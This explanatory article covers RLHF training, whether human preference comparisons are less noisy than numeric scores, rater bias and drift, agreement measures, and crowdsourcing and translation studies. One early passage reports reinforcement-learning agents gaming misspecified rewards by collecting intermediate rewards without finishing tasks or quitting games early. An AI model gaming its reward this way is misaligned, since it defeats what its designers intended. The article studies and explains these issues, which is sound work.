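# Learning from noisy human preferences instead of scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback

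## What is preference feedback, and how does it differ from a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Chatbots are the best-known case, but researchers have also used it on simulated robots, video games and image generators. The judgements are usually preferences. A person, called the rater, looks at two or more outputs and picks the best one, without saying how good any of them is.

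In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get larger rewards. The reward is computed by a rule that somebody has to write, which is easy for chess and very hard for "a helpful answer" or "a tidy kitchen". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of slightly wrong rules, under which some agents piled up intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task and others quit a game early to avoid losing points. Asking people for their judgement avoids the need to write such a rule.

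### Reward, policy, trajectory and bandit

Take someone who cooks dinner for a family every evening. The cook's habits, meaning the rule that picks the next action given what is in the pan, are the policy. One evening's run of situations and actions, from opening the fridge to serving, is a trajectory. A reward would be a number for each step, say +1 for browning the onions and −5 for burning the sauce. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its return:

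$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Preference feedback can compare two whole trajectories, as when a family says that yesterday's dinner was better than today's. The family doesn't score each step of the cooking, as a reward function would, so the cook still has to work out which step made the difference.

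Now suppose the cook only picks one of five frozen meals each evening, and the freezer is refilled by morning, so tonight's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Planning ahead doesn't help here, so the only difficulty is finding the best meal without eating too many bad ones. Chatbot training can be treated as a bandit problem, with each prompt as one round and the whole answer as a single action, or each word can count as an action, which makes the answer a trajectory.

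### The three steps of training

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the standard process for language models in three steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it in four, because it includes the supervised training on example answers that comes first.

Developers first have the model write several answers to the same prompt, and raters say which are better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers want these answers to come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels for one model's answers work poorly for training another. Most developers buy the labels from specialist firms. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000. He says the labels typically arrive in weekly batches over six weeks.

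The developers then fit a reward model to the judgements. This is usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. They train it to give the preferred answer a higher reward than the rejected one, most often using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that one answer is preferred. The reward model can then grade answers that no human has seen.

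In the last step the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model grades each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes highly graded answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's grade for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the model that training started from. With a weak penalty, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns, even a small gap in reward between two answers can move a lot of probability from one to the other. Small mistakes in the judgements can therefore become large ones in the finished system.

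In robotics and games, the steps often run in a loop, with raters answering new questions as the policy improves. Direct preference optimization, which is popular for language models, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

A reward model can also be trained on ratings instead of comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on simulated ratings from 1 to 10 as well as on simulated comparisons. For ratings, they minimised the squared difference between the predicted reward and the rating, and for comparisons they used the Bradley–Terry formula. They then trained the policy the same way in both cases.

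### One pair of answers, five formats

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. Answer A gives six minutes in boiling water and then a cold bath. Answer B discusses egg sizes and altitude, and ends with a range of four to twelve minutes. The same rater, with the same opinion, could record it in any of these ways:

| Format | What the rater records | Kind of feedback |
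|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | A gets 8, B gets 5 | Cardinal |
| 5-point rating | A gets 4, B gets 3 | Cardinal, if the steps are equal in size |
| Thumbs up or down | Up for both | Ordinal, with two levels |
| Pairwise comparison | A is better than B | Ordinal |
| Ranking, with two more answers C and D | A, then D, then B, then C | Ordinal |

Feedback is cardinal when the differences between numbers are supposed to mean something, so that an 8 is three units better than a 5, and ordinal when it gives only an order. The 5-point rating is a borderline case. A rater may feel that the step from 2 to 3 is much bigger than the step from 4 to 5, but anyone who fits a reward model to the raw numbers treats these steps as equal.

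This distinction is separate from whether the rater judges an answer alone or beside others. A rater can give a thumbs-up to a single answer, but that doesn't measure how good the answer is. Metz and colleagues class such binary judgements with ratings because a trainer can code them as 1 and −1, but the trainer, not the rater, chooses the distance between those numbers. In the egg example, the thumbs don't even distinguish A from B.

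A number can also record a comparison. According to Lambert, raters using the most common interface compare a pair of responses on a scale, such as five steps from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better", and the interface stores the result as an integer. Anthropic's early work on its Claude chatbot used an eight-step scale, which has no option for a tie, and reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model.

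Designers also differ on how to handle pairs that a rater cannot rank. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback, encodes "A wins" as (1, 0) and a tie as (0.5, 0.5), or half a win each. Other projects add an "incomparable" button and discard those pairs. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the four eggs in the table yield six comparisons.

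### Where the noise comes from

Label noise is variation in judgements that does not reflect a difference in quality. Several different things can cause it or something that looks like it.

Raters are inconsistent. The same person may prefer answer A on Monday and answer B on Friday, even if only their mood or attention has changed. This probably happens mostly when the answers are close in quality. Metz and colleagues model this in their simulated raters by adding random error to the underlying reward, so the label flips mainly for pairs of nearly equal quality.

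Raters also use scales differently. Two people may hold the same view of the egg answers, but one never scores above 7 and the other rarely scores below it. Pooling their scores makes an answer with a 9 from the generous rater look better than one with a 7 from the strict rater, even when it isn't. Thumbs ratings have a similar problem because each rater has their own threshold for "good enough". In a pairwise comparison, the same person judges both answers in one sitting, so their strictness applies equally to both and doesn't affect which one they prefer.

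Two users can also disagree without either making a mistake. One wants a time in minutes, and the other wants to understand why altitude matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that preference labels depend on instructions, culture, time pressure and ambiguity, and that two reasonable annotators may differ. Strictly speaking, this disagreement is not noise, because the annotators value different things and report their preferences correctly. But a dataset with only one label per pair offers no way to tell it apart from error.

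Carelessness is one source of noise, and perhaps the most common worry with crowd workers. People rush, skim or click at random, and a few sabotage the task. Unlike errors from honest uncertainty, careless errors can occur as readily on easy pairs as on hard ones. A well-known 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues simulated roughly this kind of human error by flipping 10% of all labels, regardless of how close the pair was. Yuan and colleagues filtered their crowdsourced labels in two rounds to reduce such errors.

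A shared bias is different from random noise. The textbook's example is a rater who favors a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. If most raters do this, collecting more labels only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### Measuring agreement

Intra-rater reliability is how closely a rater agrees with their own earlier judgements of the same items, and inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree with each other. Inconsistency and carelessness lower both. Differences in scale use and real disagreement also lower inter-rater reliability, so a low value could have any of these causes.

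Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because raters agree now and then by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the raters' actual disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if all their labels were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

To see why the correction matters, suppose two raters judge the same ten answers. Each gives nine thumbs up and one thumb down, but they pick different answers for the thumb down. They agree on eight answers and disagree on two, or 20%. Because most of the ratings are thumbs up, shuffling them at random would still produce disagreement on about 19% of answers. Alpha is therefore about −0.06, no better than chance.

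The measure of disagreement depends on the feedback format. Two comparison labels either match or differ, but for scores, analysts usually square the difference, so 2 against 8 counts 36 times as much as 7 against 8. An alpha for scores therefore does not measure quite the same thing as an alpha for comparisons, even on the same answers.

Hiring also affects these figures. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as a criterion for selecting raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, with a soft cut-off at 75%. High agreement within a team chosen this way is partly a result of the selection. High agreement also doesn't make the labels correct, since raters who were all misled by a confident tone would agree perfectly.

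### Why collect the poorer data?

Scores show which of two answers is better, unless they tie. If answer A scores 8 and answer B scores 5, A is better. But the scores can't be recovered from the preference, because "A is better than B" is equally consistent with scores of 8 and 5, 8 and 7, or 2 and 1. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

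A comparison without ties can carry at most one bit of information. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so scoring both answers in a pair can provide up to about 6.6 bits. Kaufmann and colleagues link this limited information to a known weakness of reward models trained on comparisons, which can learn to reward an irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with the preferred answers.

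The field nevertheless moved from rewards to preferences, which carry less information. In early systems such as TAMER, from 2009, people gave rewards directly. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead. Some developers now collect scores but keep only which answer scored higher. Preference pairs made from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, match the top-rated answer to each prompt with a random lower-rated one.

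The usual defence of comparisons is that they are easier to give and less noisy than scores. Kaufmann and colleagues endorse it, citing reduced bias and inconsistency. Metz and colleagues write only that people assume comparisons to be easier, while Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging one item on a short scale can be less demanding than comparing two. The defence is therefore a contested empirical claim. The advantage also has to be fairly large, because comparisons give up most of the information per label and so must be much cleaner or much cheaper than scores to be the better choice.

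### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model includes preference data used during reinforcement learning. Developers increasingly use programs to check results where they can. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on problems with known answers and on code that has to pass tests, and added feedback from AI judges for qualities that are harder to check, such as helpfulness in long tasks. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* uses human preference data to check whether better benchmark results make for a better experience. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further. For tasks without an automatic check, it replaces the conventional reward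 model with a language model that grades against written criteria, and it reports needing only a small set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, collects no new human labels and uses an existing open reward model, but cautions that the reward model's scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better answer. According to Lambert, it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the leading models comes from people and how much from AI.

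## Why do people find it easier to compare than to score?

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily, especially for simulated robots and for behaviours without a written reward, such as a backflip. Their introduction limits this claim to "some domains", and they based it on their experience of running the project rather than a measurement. They also compared training on comparisons with training on scores, but a program that knew the true reward supplied both, so that test can't show how well people use a scale.

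Older research in psychology and statistics suggests several reasons why their experience might be typical, some much better supported than others.

### Raters use different scales

To give a score, a rater has to decide what counts as a 7. Suppose the true quality of answer A is 5 and that of answer B is 6. A lenient rater who adds 2 to every score gives them 7 and 8, and a strict rater who subtracts 1 gives them 4 and 5, but both rank B above A.

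| | Answer A (quality 5) | Answer B (quality 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 7 | 8 |
| Strict rater | 4 | 5 |

If the lenient rater happens to score A and the strict rater scores B, the dataset contains a 7 for A and a 5 for B. A reward model trained on these scores learns that A is better, even though either rater would prefer B if shown both answers.

Real raters probably don't differ by a constant amount. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe each rater $j$ by an unknown function $f_j$ that turns an item's true quality $x$ into a score $f_j(x)$. They assume only that the function is strictly increasing, so a better item always gets a higher score from the same rater. In one of their examples, a moderate reviewer's 0.2 means the same as an extreme reviewer's 0.1, but the moderate reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9. A comparison cancels any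 distortion of this kind, because

$$f_j(x_B) > f_j(x_A) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad x_B > x_A$$

Simple corrections to each rater's scores miss many distortions. Suppose one rater gives three answers 4, 5 and 6, and another gives the same answers 2, 5 and 8. They rank the answers identically and have the same average, so subtracting each rater's average doesn't bring their scores closer. If a developer keeps only answers that score 7 or more, the third answer passes with the second rater but not with the first. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) makes this point about AI models acting as raters.

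In a comparison, one person always judges both answers, but scores have the same advantage when one person gives both. If the strict rater had scored both A and B, that rater would also have put B first. The reversal appears only when someone compares scores from different raters, or fits a reward model to the raw scores as if all raters used the same scale.

Even then, the scores are not worthless. Wang and Shah consider two reviewers who each see only one of two items, with chance deciding who gets which. Always trusting the higher score is no guarantee of beating a coin toss. They propose a rule that picks the item with the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap $d$ between the scores, for example

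$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{1+d}\right)$$

In the example above, the scores are either 7 for A and 5 for B, or 4 for A and 8 for B. The gap is 2 when the worse item scores higher and 4 when the better one does. The rule therefore picks B with probability 1/6 in the first case and 9/10 in the second, or about 53% on average. Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats a coin toss for any pair of increasing scales. The gain here is small, and they exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, in which people's scores may not match their own rankings. But the result refutes the common belief that only the order within each rater's scores carries information.

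Comparisons can't remove disagreement that comes from raters valuing different things. If two people want different things from the boiled-egg answer, there is no shared true quality $x$ for their scales to distort, so they will disagree whether they score the two answers or choose between them.

### A rater's scale drifts

A rater's scale can also change during a session. A person scoring the first answer doesn't yet know how good the others will be. Wang and Pananjady (2022) study this problem in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, in settings such as figure skating, where judges score each skater before seeing the next. They cite earlier research in which performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2% on average. Other studies they review found that judges and loan officers tended to make the opposite decision to their previous one, and that interviewers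 became harsher after grading earlier candidates generously.

A careful rater can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone sees $n$ answers in random order and has to report each one's final rank, from 1 for the worst to $n$ for the best, before seeing the next. To keep the squared error as small as possible, the rater should report the rank they expect the answer to end up with. If the answer is $r$-th from the bottom among the $t$ answers seen so far, that is

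$$\frac{r(n+1)}{t+1}$$

With five answers, the first one always gets a 3. The second gets a 4 if it is better than the first, and a 2 if it is worse. Only the last answer can get a 1 or a 5. If the best answer comes first and the second-best comes last, the best gets a 3 and the second-best gets a 4, even though the rater has made no mistake. Wang and Pananjady prove that a rater with this goal does best by scoring this way. In their crowdsourcing experiments, scores depended on an item's position and on how it compared with earlier ones.

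Experience reduces drift. Wang and Pananjady give the example of full-time GRE essay graders, who read enough essays to develop a stable sense of what is normal, and whose employers can check them by mixing in calibration essays. This works when the overall quality of the essays changes slowly. In RLHF, the answers are supposed to improve as training goes on, so a rater who learned what "average" means in the first week may be using an outdated standard by the sixth.

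A rater comparing two answers can use each as a reference point for the other. Even if what the rater saw earlier has shifted their standard, they apply the same standard to both answers, at least if they read them together.

### Feedback depends on what the rater expects

People who train an agent with rewards also react to how it has behaved so far. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked crowd workers to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

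The workers first learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a needlessly long way around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog then made three trips, which the researchers had programmed in advance. On the first two it behaved as the workers expected. On the third, every dog took the alright route. MacGlashan and colleagues looked at the feedback for the first step of this last trip, which was the same step in the same place for everyone:

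| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The workers tended to reward the step if the dog had behaved badly before, and to punish it otherwise. A learning algorithm that treats these numbers as a fixed reward for the step will get contradictory feedback as the dog improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people report roughly how much better an action is than what they expected. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this quantity the advantage:

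$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the current policy $\pi$ after that, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from the start. To simplify, suppose crossing the green squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest route 3. A trainer who expects a bad dog then gives the detour +1, while one who expects a good dog gives it −1. Praise for the shortest route also fades to zero as the dog learns to take it every time. This may explain why other researchers had seen trainers give less feedback as training went on, although the trainers may just have been tired.

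The advantage matches the data only loosely. When an alright dog takes the alright route again, the advantage is 0, but workers gave such dogs clearly negative feedback. Perhaps they were punishing a failure to improve. The workers were also training a dog, and people who grade answers using written instructions might keep a steadier standard.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, that uses this behaviour rather than treating it as noise, because it treats feedback as an advantage. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback expresses an advantage, a reward or a target policy. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

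A rater's expectation should matter less for comparisons than for scores. If a rater judges two actions in the same situation against the same expectation $V$, then $Q_1 - V$ is greater than $Q_2 - V$ exactly when $Q_1$ is greater than $Q_2$. This is an inference from the formula, since the dog experiment didn't include comparisons.

### The psychology of relative judgement

Psychologists were studying comparisons long before anyone used them to train machines. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that a person comparing the same two things on different occasions doesn't always give the same verdict. He proposed that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions of A and B have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$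 and a correlation $r$, the variance of the difference between them is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Thurstone describes someone judging two handwriting samples in an unusually generous mood. Both look a little better than usual, so the correlation $r$ between the two judgments is positive and the mood's effect partly cancels in the comparison. With both standard deviations at 1, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance of the difference from 2 to 0.4. He also describes an opposite effect, in which a very fine sample makes the one beside it look worse, making $r$ negative and exaggerating the difference.

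For complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, Thurstone thought it safe to assume that $r$ is about zero, though he gave no data. If he was right and the same is true of chatbot answers, comparing two answers side by side cancels a rater's lasting strictness but little of the effect of their passing moods. He also wrote that his assumptions hold for pooled judgements from many people only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

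Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments on absolute judgement. In one, listeners heard a single tone and had to say which of a numbered set it was. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they often made mistakes. However many tones there were, listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, enough to tell about six tones apart. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. Across all the qualities Miller considered, the average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

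A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment Miller describes, people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. They did about equally well whether they could choose any number from 0 to 100 or only the positions the experimenter used. If a similar limit applied to judging the quality of answers, a score from 1 to 10 would carry less information than the 3.3 bits that ten options allow.

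It is unclear whether Miller's limit applies to scoring answers, because it is for things that vary in only one way, and an answer can vary in accuracy, clarity, politeness and length. When listeners separately rated six properties of a sound, they could distinguish about 150 categories. This seems to favor several separate ratings, say for accuracy and for tone, over a single overall score. Still, the first remedy Miller lists for the limits of absolute judgement is to make relative judgements instead.

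These experiments are puzzling because people can easily tell neighbouring tones apart when they hear them as a pair. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews this evidence. Two neighbouring items that people identify almost perfectly when they are the only two become much harder to identify within a larger set. Spreading the tones further apart hardly helps once people can distinguish each one from the next, so the difficulty isn't in hearing the difference.

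Their explanation is that people have no lasting internal scale. In their model, a listener judges how far the current tone is from the previous one and adds that distance to the previous tone's correct number, which the experimenter has just revealed. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds two steps higher, the listener says 6. Every absolute judgement in the model is therefore a comparison with something remembered. The model also reproduces an error pattern found in many experiments, in which answers shift towards the previous item and, more weakly, away from earlier ones.

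Other psychologists dispute the model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture, in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), objected that it doesn't predict their finding that people do better after a large jump between items. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that it does if researchers estimate its parameters from individual trials, although it underestimates the improvement. A later paper, *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, presents two experiments as evidence against the idea that people identify items by relative judgement. So Stewart, Brown and Chater's strongest claim, that scoring is really a form of comparison, remains unsettled. There is much better evidence that earlier items influence scores, and this influence is enough to make scores depend on the order of the questions. It is less clear how strong the influence is for raters of AI answers,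 who judge much richer material and don't usually learn the "correct" score after each one.

### Comparing can change the verdict

Comparing may also be easier because some qualities are hard to judge on their own. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe a study in which people imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw only one candidate offered more if it was the one with better grades ($32,700 against $26,800). People who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate ($33,200 against $31,200).

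Most people don't know whether 70 programs is a lot until they see it next to 10, but they can judge a grade average immediately. Hsee and colleagues conclude that qualities which are hard to judge alone count for more when people compare options side by side. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) infer from crowdsourcing experiments that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one.

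The programmer study complicates the case for comparisons because it found a different preference rather than a less noisy measurement of the same one. Chatbot users often see just one answer, while the rater sees two, so the rater may pick an answer for an extra detail whose absence a user would never have noticed. But if that detail is a correct safety warning, the user might still want the rater to reward it.

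### Where comparing is hard

Comparisons are least reliable when the answers are nearly equal. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, a rater's impressions of the two answers are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The rater then picks the better answer about 92% of the time when the true difference is 2, but only about 53% of the time when it is 0.1. A rater giving scores could give both answers a 7, and a tie option lets a rater comparing them do the same. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, annotators first score each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then state a preference or a tie.

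Answers can also be good in different ways. One might be accurate but dull and another lively but vague, and a rater then has to decide how much each quality matters, perhaps differently each time. Suppose a rater prefers whichever answer wins on at least two of three qualities:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

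Comparisons can form a circle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so no answer is best. Giving each answer a single score can't produce such a circle. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI models as raters, lists these circles among the weaknesses of comparisons, along with preferences that depend on which other answers are available. Open-ended questions may have no best answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) therefore includes both ratings and comparisons from many people, with 25 ratings for each answer in the rating task, so that researchers can study the spread of opinions as well as the average.

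Long answers remove part of the advantage of seeing both at once. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, so a person could easily hold two in mind together. Raters needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond a certain length, judging time rose roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Someone comparing two 2,000-word reports has to read one and remember it while reading the other. This resembles the sequential judgements that make scoring difficult, and it takes about twice as much reading as scoring one report. In the Atari games, though, Christiano and colleagues often found longer clips easier to compare than single frames, because they gave more context.

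Finally, the way answers are displayed can influence the choice. A rater may favor the answer on the left, or the one they read first, whatever it contains. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* warns that this bias, and a bias towards longer answers, are more likely to appear in comparisons than in scores. *Command A* describes shuffling the order of the answers to avoid position bias. Over many pairs, shuffling stops either model from gaining an unfair advantage, but it doesn't correct individual labels. If a rater picks the left-hand answer out of habit, the label is still wrong half the time, so shuffling turns the bias into label noise. It also doesn't reduce the bias towards longer answers.

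## Which format is noisier when both are measured?

To find out which format is noisier, researchers have to collect scores and comparisons for the same items. Studies that have done this have reached different conclusions, partly because they used different items and raters, and partly because they counted different things as noise.

### Seven tasks with crowd workers

In their 2014 study, Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to answer with numbers or to compare the same items in pairs. In one experiment, some workers estimated how much of a box a circle filled, while the others picked the bigger of two circles.

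To compare the formats, the researchers converted the scores into preferences. If a worker gave one image 70 points and another 55, they counted it as a preference for the first. Equal scores counted as half an error. Five tasks had a correct answer. For the other two, advertising taglines and search results, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

In the 2014 paper, comparisons produced fewer errors on all seven tasks. A year later, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures in which comparisons win on six:

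| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
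| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The revision matters most for the distances between cities, where the 2014 paper reported a 46% error for scores. For taglines, the earlier figures were 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores.

Several of the remaining gaps are small. About 50 workers did each version of a task. Even if each had judged ten pairs independently, an error rate near 40% would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so the results for spelling and taglines could easily be chance. The gaps are much bigger for circles and piano notes, where people judge a single physical property, size or pitch. Rating taglines for originality, clarity and relevance is more like grading a chatbot's answers, and comparisons had no advantage in that task.

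For circles, scores probably had a higher error rate than direct comparisons mainly because of ties. If every answer were either right or wrong, an error rate of 17% would come with a standard deviation of 0.38. Shah and colleagues report 0.31, which implies that workers gave both circles the same number in roughly 18% of pairs. Half of those ties count as errors, which accounts for about 9 of the 17 percentage points. By this estimate, workers who gave numbers put the circles in the wrong order only about 8% of the time, compared with 6% for workers who compared them directly. For piano notes, ties account for only about 4 of the 29 points by the same calculation, which leaves a gap of about 5 points between scores and comparisons.

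The time saving is also hard to interpret. Comparisons took workers 44% to 73% as long as scores, but Shah and colleagues report the time for a whole task without the number of pairs in it. If each of the ten photographs appeared once, there were only five pairs. Workers then spent about 6 seconds on each comparison and 7 seconds on each age estimate, so nearly all of the saving came from answering fewer questions. For piano notes, each comparison seems to have been faster than each score. The pairs in that task linked all ten notes, which takes at least nine comparisons. If every worker saw the same pairs, a comparison took at most about 7 seconds, while a score took about 13.

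### Why information theory allows this

It may seem impossible for comparisons to be more accurate than scores. Anyone can turn two scores into an order, so the scores should contain everything that a comparison does and more. Information theory has a theorem of this kind, the data processing inequality. Let $Q$ be the true quality of two items, $S$ the two scores a rater gives them, and $O$ the order computed from those scores. Then

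$$I(Q;O) \le I(Q;S)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No calculation on the scores can add information about quality that the scores didn't contain.

A rater who compares two circles looks at both of them again. This new judgement isn't computed from $S$, so the theorem doesn't limit how informative it can be. The theorem would apply if raters instead compared items by scoring both in their heads, with the same errors as when they write scores down, and then reporting which score was higher.

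Suppose the true difference between two items is 1 and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two scores then has an error of about 1.41, and the scores put the items in the right order about 76% of the time. If looking at both items together reduces the error in the perceived difference to 0.7, a direct comparison is right about 92% of the time, even though it produces less data than two scores. Shah and colleagues' results for circles and piano notes are consistent with this, although they don't show how people reach their judgements.

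Turning scores into orders also discards the size of the differences, which is the main advantage of scores. Shah and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis for three of the tasks, keeping the scores as numbers and pooling the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a much lower mean squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a slightly lower one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). The errors were nearly equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores).

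They also measured how well the pooled estimates ordered the items, using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Comparisons did better on all three tasks, but the result for distances looks suspicious. Scores reached a tau of only 0.085 there, so about 54% of pairs were in the right order. That fits the 46% error rate in the 2014 paper but is hard to reconcile with the revised 20%. The pooled figures are the same in both versions of the paper, so they may be based on the uncorrected data.

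### Students judging translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, studied a task much closer to RLHF. They had people judge machine translations, trained reward models on the judgements, and used those models to improve a translation system.

The researchers took 400 German sentences from TED talks and had two systems translate each into English. They chose pairs of similar length but different quality, as measured by overlap with a human translation. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Another 14 compared the translations in pairs and could also choose "no preference". All the students were fluent in both languages. A quarter of the items came up twice, to check whether each rater answered consistently.

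| Krippendorff's alpha | Scores | Scores, standardised per rater | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Different raters agreed about equally well in both formats, and not very well in either. Raters agreed with themselves more when making comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.16$). This doesn't show that the formats are equally consistent, because the groups had only 14 and 16 people and individual raters varied a lot (the standard deviation was about 0.2 in both groups), so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1. The alphas for the two formats are also only roughly comparable.

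The students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves but did not agree with each other any more, possibly because they had different priorities and each applied their own consistently. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the pairwise task had more items that raters could disagree about, especially when the two translations were similar and both contained errors.

The students who compared translations found their task slightly easier than the students who scored them did, rating it 5.7 on average against 4.8, on a scale where 10 meant "very easy". Those comparing had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad. Those scoring had trouble weighing different kinds of errors against each other, and with long sentences that had few but serious errors.

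### Standardising each rater's scores

Kreutzer and colleagues improved agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28 without collecting any new data. If rater $j$ gives item $i$ the score $s_{ij}$, and that rater's scores have mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $d_j$, the standardised score is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - m_j}{d_j}$$

Subtracting the mean removes a rater's strictness, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a habit of using only the middle or the whole of the scale. A rater who gives three answers 4, 5 and 6 and one who gives them 2, 5 and 8 both end up with about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The improvement was statistically significant and suggests that some of the apparent disagreement between raters came from different uses of the scale. Raters' agreement with themselves didn't change, because a rater is equally strict on both occasions.

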